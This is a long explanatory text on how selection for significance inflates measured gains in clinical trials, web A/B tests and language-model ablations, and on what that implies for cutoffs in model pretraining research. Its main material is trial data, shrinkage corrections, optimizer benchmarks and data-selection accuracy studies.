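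The best-known trial of this kind tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and aspirin in people with a suspected heart attack. Several trials of clot-dissolving drugs in the 1960s and 1970s had produced results that seemed to conflict, but none had more than 750 patients. If the true benefit was the one the large trial later measured, such conflict was to be expected, because a trial of 750 patients would have reached significance about 24% of the time and favoured the placebo about one time in ten.

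The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, reported on 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. To enter a patient, a doctor made one telephone call and filled in no forms. The main condition was that the doctor was uncertain whether the treatment would help. Half the patients received streptokinase and half a placebo infusion. Independently, half received a month of daily aspirin and half placebo tablets. In this factorial design every patient counts towards both tests, so the researchers could study two treatments for the price of one. The table gives deaths from vascular causes within five weeks. (The odds of death are the number who die divided by the number who survive.)

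| Comparison | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without | Reduction in odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase against placebo | 9.2% | 12.0% | 25% |
| Aspirin against placebo | 9.4% | 11.8% | 23% |
| Both against neither | 8.0% | 13.2% | 42% |

Streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.8 percentage points and aspirin by 2.4. Neither effect was dramatic, but together the drugs prevented about 52 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with giving neither. That is 5.2 points, so the two effects added up almost exactly. Separate tests of each drug against placebo could not have shown that they would.

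In ISIS-2, streptokinase also significantly reduced the odds of death, by 17%, among patients who entered the trial 5 to 24 hours after their pain began. Animal studies had suggested that it might help only in the first few hours. Among patients who entered at 13 to 24 hours, the measured reduction was 21%, but the p-value was 0.08. Applying the 5% rule to that group alone would have meant dropping the treatment for those patients.

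GISSI, an Italian trial with almost 12,000 patients, had already found that streptokinase reduced deaths by 19% (95% interval 10% to 28%). Some researchers later asked whether either GISSI or ISIS-2 had been necessary. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, pooled the streptokinase trials in order of date. The combined result was already significant by 1973, after eight trials with a total of 2,432 patients. On this view, trials that looked inconclusive individually had together answered the question 15 years before ISIS-2.

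Boesen and Gluud (2024) disagree, concluding in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* that both large trials were justified. Recalculating a pooled result after every trial gives it many chances to cross the 5% significance threshold by luck, so an early result needs a stricter threshold. With that correction, and allowing for variation between the trials, they found that the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, after both large trials had begun. They also doubt that the early trials belong in one analysis, because some compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that affects clotting, while others compared it with glucose or nothing, and several were unblinded.

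Pooling many weak tests can reveal a modest effect, but only if the pool includes the tests that failed. Sackett describes a meta-analysis of almost 4,000 patients which concluded that magnesium given during a heart attack saved lives. ISIS-4, a trial of 58,000 patients, then found no benefit. Selective publication can produce errors like this. Peto and colleagues (1976) pointed out in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* that if researchers publish only the trials with large differences, the first few published studies will almost always overestimate the benefit, even of a treatment that works.

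### How much significant trials exaggerate

Trials still lack the statistical power to avoid the problem. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet and two colleagues collected the main results of 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. They divided each measured effect by its standard error. These ratios vary partly because treatments differ and partly because of noise, which always contributes a variance of 1. Removing the noise let them estimate how large true effects are across the collection without knowing the true effect in any one trial.

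| | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect, in standard errors | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.72 | 3.01 |
| Power | 5% | 7% | 13% | 41% | 85% |
| Exaggeration ratio | 16 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

When a trial with median power reaches significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. The typical significant result is less inflated, because powerful trials reach significance much more often than weak ones. When a result only just reaches the 5% level and the trial's power is unknown, the median overstatement is a factor of about 1.7. Both figures assume that each trial's estimate was unbiased before selection for significance.

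Most trials aim for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect that doctors would consider worthwhile. About 88% of the trials had less than 80% power for the actual effect, in many cases because the treatment did less than its developers had hoped, so the low power does not mean that researchers miscalculated. A machine learning team's ablations will be similarly underpowered if the team sizes them to detect a one-point gain and most useful changes add a third of a point.

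*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that very large trials tend to give negative results and show a significant benefit far less often than typical late-stage trials do. Part of the reason may be that researchers launch such trials only when they are truly uncertain about the treatment. But the finding limits how far we can take Yusuf and his colleagues' argument. They showed that small trials miss moderate benefits, not that most treatments with a disappointing small trial have a moderate benefit.

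### Adding up the gains of launched features

An A/B test is the closest industrial parallel to an ablation, with the current product as the baseline. Companies often add up the measured gains of everything they launched to see how much each team contributed. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (Kessler, 2024), written at Amazon, shows that this can greatly overstate a team's impact and lead a company to misallocate resources. A team that runs small, noisy tests has more inflated gains than one that runs large tests, so it can look more productive when it isn't.

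In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) proposed a correction for the measured total. By the formula from the worked example, a change that passes is overstated by e·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) on average, and the chance of passing is 1 − Φ(z). Multiplying the two gives e·φ(z), the amount each candidate is expected to add to the overstatement of the total, counting zero when it fails. The company sums this amount over every test it ran, including the failures. For the invented laboratory, 90 worthless candidates at 0.054 points each and ten useful ones at 0.242 each give 7.3 points, which is the gap between its measured total of 13.6 and its true total of 6.3.

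Calculating z requires the true effects, but the company has only measured ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, explain that Lee and Shen's method takes one correction step from the measured effects, and that it applies to a group of features but not to each one. When noise dominates, the method can correct too much, because some worthless candidates measure close to the cutoff by luck and it treats their true effects as close to the cutoff too. In the laboratory it would subtract about 11.5 points on average instead of 7.3, and report a total of 2.1.

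Deng and colleagues also measured the winner's curse in real tests. They took 1,026 experiments from one product team and randomly split the users in each into two halves. In 168 experiments, the first half showed an effect on engagement with a p-value below 0.1. If none of the changes had affected engagement, about 103 would have met that threshold by chance. In those 168 experiments, the second half, which was not used to select them, showed smaller effects on average. The gap was wider in experiments with fewer than about 20 million users and nearly disappeared for the largest effects.

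### Rare large successes

Deng and colleagues' finding about very large effects fits the fat-tailed pattern that Azevedo and colleagues found at Bing. An invented example shows why many rough tests work better than a few precise ones when effects follow that pattern.

Suppose a company has enough users to run either 400 tests with a standard error of 1 point or 100 tests, each with four times as many users and a standard error of half a point. In one invented pool of ideas, true effects follow a bell curve with an average of −0.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In another, one idea in 100 adds 10 points and each of the rest subtracts half a point. The company uses the best cutoff in every case.

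| Pool of ideas | True gain from 400 rough tests | True gain from 100 precise tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Rare large successes | 40 points | 10 points |

With the bell curve, the good ideas are only slightly better than the bad ones, and rough tests can't tell them apart. But if some ideas add 10 points, they are obvious even in a rough test, so the company does best to test as many as it can. It can also use a strict cutoff of about 5 points and lose almost nothing. The company would need 400 ideas as good as the first 100, which is plausible for a website with many product teams but much less so for heart drugs.

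A fat-tailed pool can still contain valuable modest gains. If another 30 of every 100 ideas added half a point each, a 5-point cutoff would discard nearly all of them, losing about 15 points, more than the 10 points from the single large success. Whether a strict rule loses much of the total gain therefore depends on how that gain divides between rare large improvements and common small ones. A company can find out only by recording small effects as carefully as large ones.

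### Netflix tests its own launch rule

Chou and colleagues used 123 past tests to estimate how much each of three launch rules would have improved the long-term outcomes Netflix cares about, such as whether subscribers stay. These outcomes hardly change during a short experiment, so teams use a proxy metric to decide what to launch. A proxy metric is a more sensitive measure that they expect to move with the long-term outcomes. The existing rule launched the version with the largest significant gain on the old proxy. The second rule did the same with a new proxy. The third launched the version with the largest gain on the new proxy if either proxy showed a significant gain.

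The winner's curse also affects this comparison. On the raw data, the either-proxy rule looked far better than the rule that used only the new proxy. When the researchers chose the winners using one group of users and measured them on another, the two rules performed about equally well. Both still beat the existing rule, the either-proxy rule by about 33%.

The p-values for that improvement were between 0.07 and 0.09, so Netflix would have kept its old rule if it had required significance at the 5% level. The researchers recommended the change anyway because the possible gain was large and the new rule would be easy to implement, and Netflix adopted it. That was reasonable given their evidence, though the true improvement may well be smaller than 33%.

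Proxies can also mislead when chance affects them and the real goal together. Highly engaged users tend to stay subscribed, so a version that happens to get more of them will look better on both engagement and retention. But clickbait may raise engagement without making anyone stay. A company that compares proxies on the raw results can therefore prefer one that matches the real goal's random variation to one that matches its true effects. In simulations, Chou and colleagues' split-data method ranked the proxies correctly and the raw method did not. The same risk exists when a team selects training changes on one benchmark and confirms them on another using the same pair of models, because a lucky run can raise both scores.

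### Two corrections from 2026

Meta had unusually good data for testing corrections. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) took 167 experiments that Meta had run a second time on new users and compared each first estimate, with and without shrinkage, to the result of the repeat.

To avoid shrinking large successes too hard, Mudd and colleagues let the variance of true effects grow with the measured effect, where ordinary shrinkage uses one value for every experiment. If x is the measured effect, e its standard error and t the variance of true effects estimated from past experiments, their estimate is

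x · v / (v + e²), where v = (x² + t) / 4

With t = 0.26, the new formula shrinks measured gains of 2, 3 and 4 points for the laboratory's candidates to about 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2. The correct values were 0.5, 1.7 and 2.8, while the bell-curve formula gave 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The new formula shrinks modest gains too little in a pool where most candidates do nothing, but it keeps most of the large ones.

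At Meta, the average error of the raw estimates was 1.280 thousandths. Ordinary shrinkage reduced it to 1.121, and the new method reduced it to 1.012, which is 21% less than the raw error. The repeats were noisy too, so even a perfect estimate of the true effect would not have matched them exactly. The new method therefore probably reduced the error relative to the true effects by more than 21%.

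This kind of shrinkage works without a separate correction for selection when a company tests many different changes and launches the best. Mudd and colleagues warn that it fails if a team tests a single change repeatedly and uses only the tests that passed. A researcher who keeps adjusting an idea until one run clears the cutoff, and then reports that run, is doing something close to this.

Berman and colleagues compared a wider set of corrections in simulated experiments with 20 to 100 participants and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting best forecast the winner's performance when the options were equal or nearly so. In cross-fitting, the experimenter picks the winner on one half of the data, measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When the better option led by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the raw average was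 best, because the experiment nearly always picked the right option and there was little bias to remove.

They also consider a company that tests challengers against a default it has already optimised, which is the situation in which most ablations take place. Most challengers then have no effect, and the winner's uncorrected result is at its most misleading. For this case they propose a new way to calculate confidence intervals, and in all of their simulations the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

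### Why the two fields chose differently

Medicine and web companies face different distributions of true effects. Yusuf, Collins and Peto argue that most treatments with large effects on common fatal diseases are already known, so researchers have to measure moderate effects precisely. Web companies still occasionally find large effects, and they can look for them with thousands of inexpensive tests a year.

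Adopting a useless treatment is also worse than adopting a useless online feature. In ISIS-2, 0.5% of patients on streptokinase had bleeding that required a transfusion, compared with 0.2% on placebo. The drug saves enough lives to justify that risk, but a drug with the same side effects and no benefit would only do harm. A company can usually switch off a disappointing feature. Even so, Chou and colleagues note that a stricter threshold may suit firms that lose a lot from false discoveries, and at Bing a very small burden from each launch was enough to justify a stricter threshold.

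Small gains accumulate across patients in medicine and across changes on a website. A moderate medical benefit is valuable because millions of people may receive the same treatment, though any one patient can take only so many drugs. A website can contain hundreds of small improvements at once. Companies usually assume that these gains add up, but Chou and colleagues acknowledge that they might not if two teams launch changes that do the same job.

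Neither field responded to moderate effects by setting anything like a fixed minimum on the measured gain. If doctors had required every trial to show that a treatment halved deaths, enrolling 17,187 patients would only have made them more likely to reject both streptokinase and aspirin.

### What carries over to model training

Model training resembles online testing in that there are many ideas to try and the gains accumulate. Each change that passes becomes part of the baseline, so a recipe can contain dozens of modest improvements. Model developers have less evidence than online testers that these gains add up, but they could check with a factorial design like that of ISIS-2. Testing two changes would take four runs (neither change, each alone, and both). Every run contributes to both estimates, and the run with both changes shows whether their effects overlap.

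The distribution of true effects is uncertain. Amodei describes small, medium and very large gains, which suggests a fat-tailed distribution, but he doesn't say how often each occurs. About thirteen of the small gains equal one very large one. If a laboratory finds fifty small gains for every very large one, most of its progress comes from changes that a strict cutoff would remove. If it finds only five, most of its progress comes from the very large gains.

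Before the main run, a team can remove a doubtful change about as easily as a website can switch off a feature. Once the run is under way, removing a change may mean retraining for weeks, so a harmful one is closer to a bad drug. It therefore makes sense to use a lenient rule in early screening and a strict one just before the main run, provided that the early stages keep enough candidates for the later ones to test.

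Measuring the effect of a machine learning change is much harder than measuring an effect in an A/B test. A test with a million users contains a million nearly independent observations, so the company can calculate the standard error from a single experiment. A team that trains each version once has many benchmark answers, but each version's answers all come from the same run, so the team cannot use them to estimate how much results vary between seeds. If the team chooses the winner on half of the benchmark questions and estimates its improvement on the other half, it removes the bias from lucky questions, but it needs new runs to remove the bias from a lucky training run.

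Shrinkage also requires a long record of comparable experiments. Meta had 167 pairs and Netflix used 123 past tests, all on products that were already running. A laboratory may run as many ablations, but its baseline, model size and benchmarks keep changing, so the effects of last year's changes may not predict the effects of this year's well. The laboratory can still keep the results of the changes it dropped, which takes little effort and lets it pool repeated weak tests of the same idea.

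The largest difference is that an ablation uses a small model to make a decision about a large one, whereas clinical trials enrol the kind of patients who will later receive the treatment and A/B tests use the company's actual users. Yusuf and his colleagues could assume that a treatment that helps one group of patients rarely harms another, but developers cannot assume the same across model sizes, as Hugging Face's example of scientific papers suggests. More runs of the small model reduce measurement noise, but not the uncertainty about whether its results hold for the large one.

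## Architecture and optimizer changes in language model pretraining

Researchers have re-tested dozens of published changes to language model training, and most of the gains shrank or disappeared. Noise explains only part of this. Some of the original comparisons were unfair, and some changes may help small models more than large ones.

### Published changes, tested again

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. By 2021 researchers had proposed many modifications to it, but few were widely used. Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt more than 40 of the modifications in one Google codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters.

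The team trained almost every version on about 34 billion tokens with the same settings, and most versions roughly matched the baseline in parameter count or computation. It scored them on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. To measure seed noise, it also trained each version five times for an eighth of the full length. In these short runs, the baseline's average loss was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

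Most of the modifications did not help. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, count about five with a meaningful benefit. The successful ones were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, and ideas that came from the same codebase.

Two of the small adjustments are now standard in open models such as Llama. SwiGLU, which changes a simple function inside each layer, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, or 2.7%. RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, lowered it from 1.838 to 1.821, or 0.9%, and made training about 5% faster. A team that required a change to lower the loss by at least 1% would have rejected RMS normalisation.

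Researchers tend to publish the modifications that tested well, so the gains were bound to shrink somewhat on retesting. But the new test may also have underestimated them, because Narang and colleagues did not retune the settings for each modification. They retuned only one, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of 25 further configurations, only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline. They argue that a useful modification should work without special tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, more of the modifications would have happened to do well with the shared settings. Both arguments are reasonable, but one case can't rule out that tuning would have let some of the others beat the baseline.

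### Newer modifications at two sizes

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with 19 newer modifications in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using the average score on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Because they tested 19 modifications at once, they used a strict significance threshold of about three standard deviations, which only two modifications passed.

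The team then tested some of the modifications in a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the eight that had looked beneficial in the smaller model, with gains in points.

| Modification | Gain at 1.2 billion | Gain at 3 billion | Strict threshold | Cutoff of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | 0.34 | 1.69 | drop | drop |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 1.39 | drop | keep |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | 0.23 | 1.18 | drop | drop |
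| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 1.07 | drop | drop |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.51 | 0.99 | drop | keep |
| Softpick | 0.93 | 0.95 | keep | keep |
| ReLU² | 0.49 | 0.93 | drop | drop |
| HybridNorm | 0.67 | training failed | keep | keep |

A half-point cutoff would have dropped four of the seven modifications that worked in the larger model, including the best one. It would have kept HybridNorm, which failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds. The strict threshold would have kept only Softpick and HybridNorm.

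The team trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have inflated all seven gains. But if the noise is similar at both sizes, that run would have to be more than four standard deviations below average to explain even the smallest gain. Most of the seven probably help, although their order is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller model can show whether a modification helps but not which one will help most. They did not retest any modification that had looked slightly harmful, so their results can't show how many useful ones looked harmful only because of noise.

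### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Papers on its rivals commonly claim a speedup of 1.4× to 2×, where 2× means reaching the same loss with half as many training tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) compared AdamW with ten of these rivals on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter.

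They tuned every optimizer in three phases:

- For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or batch size. They accepted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change helped.
- They identified the settings whose best values shifted with model size or data, and tuned only those in six more combinations.
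- They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for the largest model. For AdamW, they checked the formula against a full search at that size, and the loss was within 0.003 of the best they found.

With this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4× as fast as AdamW. The fastest, such as Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. They were about 1.3× as fast as AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, the speedup fell to about 1.1×, and a curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

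The ranking also depended on when in training the researchers compared the optimizers. As the learning rate fell towards the end of a run, the optimizers' loss curves sometimes crossed more than once. A team that stops its ablations early to save compute could therefore choose the wrong optimizer.

### Noise, tuning and model size

If the winner's curse has inflated a gain, repeating the same test with new seeds will give a smaller one on average. If the baseline was badly tuned, every repetition will show the same inflated gain until somebody tunes the baseline. If a change helps small models more than large ones, its gain will survive both repetition and careful tuning but get smaller as the model grows. Neither statistical shrinkage nor a held-out test corrects for the last two problems.

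The size of the claimed speedups helps separate these causes. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) points out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By that rule, at a loss of about 3, a 1.1× speedup lowers the loss by about 0.014 and a 2× speedup by about 0.10. If each run varies by 0.005, as the short baseline runs in the 2021 study did, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.007. The improvement from a 1.1× speedup is then only about two standard errors, which luck can easily produce, while the improvement from a 2× speedup is about 14 standard errors.

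Wen and colleagues attribute the claims of 2× to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Many of the papers had used AdamW with the settings from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters. Giving both optimizers identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair either, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay, a setting that continually pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

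Unequal tuning can also add some winner's curse. Suppose a researcher tries 50 equally good settings for a new optimizer and one for AdamW. With the same seed noise, the best of the 50 will beat the average by about 0.011 through luck, which looks like a speedup of about 1.08×. That is small next to the effect of a bad learning rate, but nearly as large as the speedup that remained at 1.2 billion parameters.

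Qiu and colleagues also attribute the fall from 1.4× to 1.1× to tuning, though it could be a real effect of model size. They tuned Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, on a model of 190 million parameters, then used formulas to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for wider networks. All three stayed about 1.4× as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged as the model grew, the speedup quickly vanished. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup fell below 1.1× in the largest model.

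It is unclear whether Muon's gain shrinks with model size. In the optimizer benchmark, the researchers checked their formula for the largest model's settings only with AdamW, so poor settings could have held Muon back. The two teams also used different batch sizes, among other differences, and neither trained a model above 1.4 billion parameters. Kimi K2's developers used a version of Muon for their trillion-parameter model, so they evidently thought it worthwhile, but that doesn't show how large the speedup was.

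### Why small models need more tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that too little tuning led earlier work to conclude that scaling laws are unreliable when fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer. Scaling laws are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters.

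No law was visible with 4 combinations per size, and the results with 16 were still too erratic to estimate one. A law was clear with 64 but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate with 256. Details that researchers often argue about, such as which parameters to count, mattered much less than the number of combinations.

Small models need this much searching because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of loss) of the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. A researcher who tries four random combinations would therefore find at least one this good about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger.

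This creates a bias against new ideas, because a baseline usually comes with good settings that others spent years finding, while a new component may get only a few attempts. Those attempts are more likely to miss good settings on smaller models, so a team that screens ideas on tiny models with little tuning will wrongly drop some that work. The optimizer papers made the opposite mistake by tuning the new method better than the baseline.

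A 4-million-parameter model is small enough to tune thoroughly. It trains in under an hour on one GPU, and 65,536 such runs take as much compute as a single run with a billion parameters.

As a test, Lourie and colleagues examined whether a transformer should normalise its activations before or after each part of a layer, a question that had occupied the field for nearly three years. The original transformer normalised them after ("post-norm"), but most later models do so before ("pre-norm"). The team trained 384 pre-norm and 1,151 post-norm models at three sizes up to 134 million parameters, using roughly as much compute in total as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

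Pre-norm had the lower loss over the range the researchers tested, and post-norm was harder to tune throughout. Extrapolating to larger sizes gave an ambiguous answer. If they allowed each design its own lowest possible loss, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm, but if they assumed the same limit for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it did better where they had data and was easier to tune. They also knew which answer the field had reached, which may have made the judgement easier.

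The difficulty of tuning post-norm was a useful warning about HybridNorm, which uses post-norm in one part of each layer. Zhao and colleagues attribute HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters to a known instability of post-norm in deep networks. This problem was not apparent from its benchmark score at 1.2 billion parameters.

These results show that small runs can be trusted to some extent, but not that a 4-million-parameter model can predict one with a trillion parameters. Small errors in a fitted law grow as researchers extrapolate it. The method also requires the training data to stay the same, so it can't be used to choose the data. When the data changes, a lower loss need not mean a more capable model.

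### Multi-query attention

A useful change can also fail because the test measures the wrong thing. A well-known example is multi-query attention, which *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed as a way to speed up text generation.

A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far. To generate each new token, the processor has to load all of these from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. In multi-query attention, the heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values, so with eight heads per layer the processor loads an eighth as much key and value data.

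Shazeer tested the idea on a translation model with 211 million parameters:

| | Standard attention | Multi-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.424 | 1.439 |
| Training time per token (microseconds) | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Generation time per token (microseconds) | 46 | 3.8 |

The change made generation about 12 times as fast, hardly affected training speed, and made the loss 1% worse. A team that judged it by training loss would reject it under any positive cutoff. More runs would not alter that decision, because the loss really is slightly worse.

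Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. By their measure, using multi-query attention was equivalent to multiplying the baseline's training compute by 0.67 in a model of about 50 million parameters, and by 0.93 in one of about 110 million. They class it among changes whose benefits appear mainly at large scale, and warn researchers not to dismiss such changes on the basis of small runs alone. The warning is sound, but multi-query attention is a poor example because the 12-fold speedup was already present in a 211-million-parameter model. Researchers could also have predicted from the memory arithmetic that the savings would matter more for longer texts. To see the benefit, the team needed to time text generation rather than train a larger model. Their result at about 110 million parameters is also puzzling, because the multi-query model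 reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline (3.535 against 3.542), yet its compute multiplier was still below 1.

*GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share keys and values. This brought quality back close to that of standard attention, while generation stayed almost as fast as with multi-query attention. Llama 3 and several other open model families now use it. A cutoff on loss alone could not have accepted the original idea, multi-query attention, but Hugging Face's rule for SmolLM3 could have, because it counts faster operation as a benefit.

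Loss can also make a bad change look harmless. When Zhao and colleagues tested Sigmoid Attention, its final loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower.

### Gains that grow with model size

Some changes do help large models more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, in models of up to 29 million parameters. At a fairly high loss, which takes little compute to reach, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much.

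The other example is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Until 2022 many followed a formula from OpenAI that favoured larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two formulas give nearly the same efficiency in small runs, but the newer one's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it had improved efficiency by 3.7× by 2023.

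They extrapolated their results to the compute of 2023 models and attributed 88% of the efficiency gain they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. The smaller changes they tested, including SwiGLU and rotary position encodings, each improved efficiency by less than 2×, and their benefit hardly varied with size. If these results are right, the gains from pretraining research are concentrated in a few large successes, which favours a strict cutoff.

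The findings warrant caution because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and the researchers did not test improvements in data. Their estimated total is about 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate from published models, and they suggest that a long tail of smaller innovations may explain part of the difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found changes that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. A list of changes that the field adopted provides little evidence about the modest ones it dropped.

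The same experiments provide some evidence on whether small gains add up. Multiplying the changes' separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7×, but together the changes gave 7.9×. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about a third smaller than predicted because the changes overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some changes hurt small models but help large ones. Even the most lenient cutoff on a single small run would reject such a change unless noise made it look like an improvement. The same would be true of any safety training that works only in larger models.

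### What a 1.1× speedup is worth

A 1.1× speedup reduces the training needed for a given loss by about 9%. On SmolLM3's main run, that would have saved about 25,000 GPU hours, enough for more than 80 of Hugging Face's standard ablations. Ten such speedups would combine to 2.6× if they were independent, or about 1.9× if they overlapped as much as the changes in the experiments above.

Detecting a gain this small is feasible. With the seed noise assumed earlier, a 1.1× speedup passes a threshold of two standard errors about half the time with one run of each version, and about 98% of the time with four runs of each. If those eight runs were the size of Hugging Face's standard ablation, they would take about 2,300 GPU hours, less than a tenth of the saving. Tuning both versions properly would add to the GPU hours.

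However, the measure has to be sensitive enough to detect small improvements. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. By the conversion from Qiu and colleagues, a team that required a 1% lower loss would reject every speedup below about 1.2×. Amodei calls gains of that size the most frequent.

Whether a team should adopt a change depends on how much running time and complexity it adds. Wen and colleagues measured speedups in tokens, but the matrix calculations in optimizers such as Muon can make each training step up to 10% slower, which could cancel a 1.1× speedup. NAdamW, a slight variation on AdamW, also had a speedup of about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, and it needs almost no extra computation. A cutoff that discards both is sensible for Muon but loses a useful gain from NAdamW. A better rule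 would subtract the extra running time from each gain and then require the remaining gain to justify the added complexity.

Two changes that both give a 1.1× speedup at one model size may perform differently at larger sizes. A speedup that was 1.3× in a smaller model may disappear in the full-size run, while one that was 1.05× may keep growing. A cutoff applied at a single size treats both changes alike. If a team tested borderline changes at two or three sizes, with settings tuned for each, it could drop the change whose speedup shrinks and keep the one whose speedup grows.

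## Choosing pretraining data from small models

A team that uses small runs to choose its training data usually trains only the winning dataset at full size, so it never learns whether a dataset it rejected would have done better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained larger models on the losing datasets too, which makes it possible to check how often choices based on small runs are correct.

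### Twenty-five datasets, 300 pairs

The team compared 25 datasets, including web collections such as C4 and FineWeb and versions of them that were filtered, mixed or deduplicated differently. On each dataset, it trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. It then ranked the datasets by the average score of their 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

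Comparing 25 datasets two at a time gives 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better 1-billion-parameter model, so guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80%, and each took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain takes several times more compute than the last. According to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an audit of the same models, no size below 1 billion parameters exceeded 89%.

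Some of the remaining errors may come from the 1-billion-parameter models themselves. On most benchmarks, the scores for some datasets had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds, so an average of three runs can put two similar datasets in the wrong order. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, also found that a slight change in learning rate can reverse a small model's ranking of two datasets.

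### Most errors are near ties

The audit puts the gap between the best and worst dataset at 7.6 points. If the 25 true averages follow a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Small models would then get 80% of pairs right if their error in comparing two datasets were typically about 2 points, counting both noise and real changes in ranking between sizes. Under these assumptions the errors would fall as follows:

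| Gap between the two datasets | Share of pairs | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 29% | 58% |
| 1 to 2 points | 25% | 29% |
| 2 to 4 points | 32% | 13% |
| Over 4 points | 14% | under 1% |

A wrong choice would lose about 1 point on average, while the average gap between two datasets is 2.2 points. An accuracy of 80% is therefore better than it sounds for a single choice between two datasets.

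The near ties matter more to a team that makes dozens of small data decisions, such as how strictly to filter or how much code to include. If each correct decision is worth half a point, a team relying on small runs would get only about 60% of them right. A one-point improvement cutoff would keep 40% of the half-point improvements and 23% of the changes that do half a point of harm. Compared with a cutoff of zero, the average adopted change would be slightly better, but the team would keep a third fewer improvements. Complexity is also a weaker reason for a cutoff here than in architecture research, because changing a filter setting often adds nothing that later experiments have to work around.

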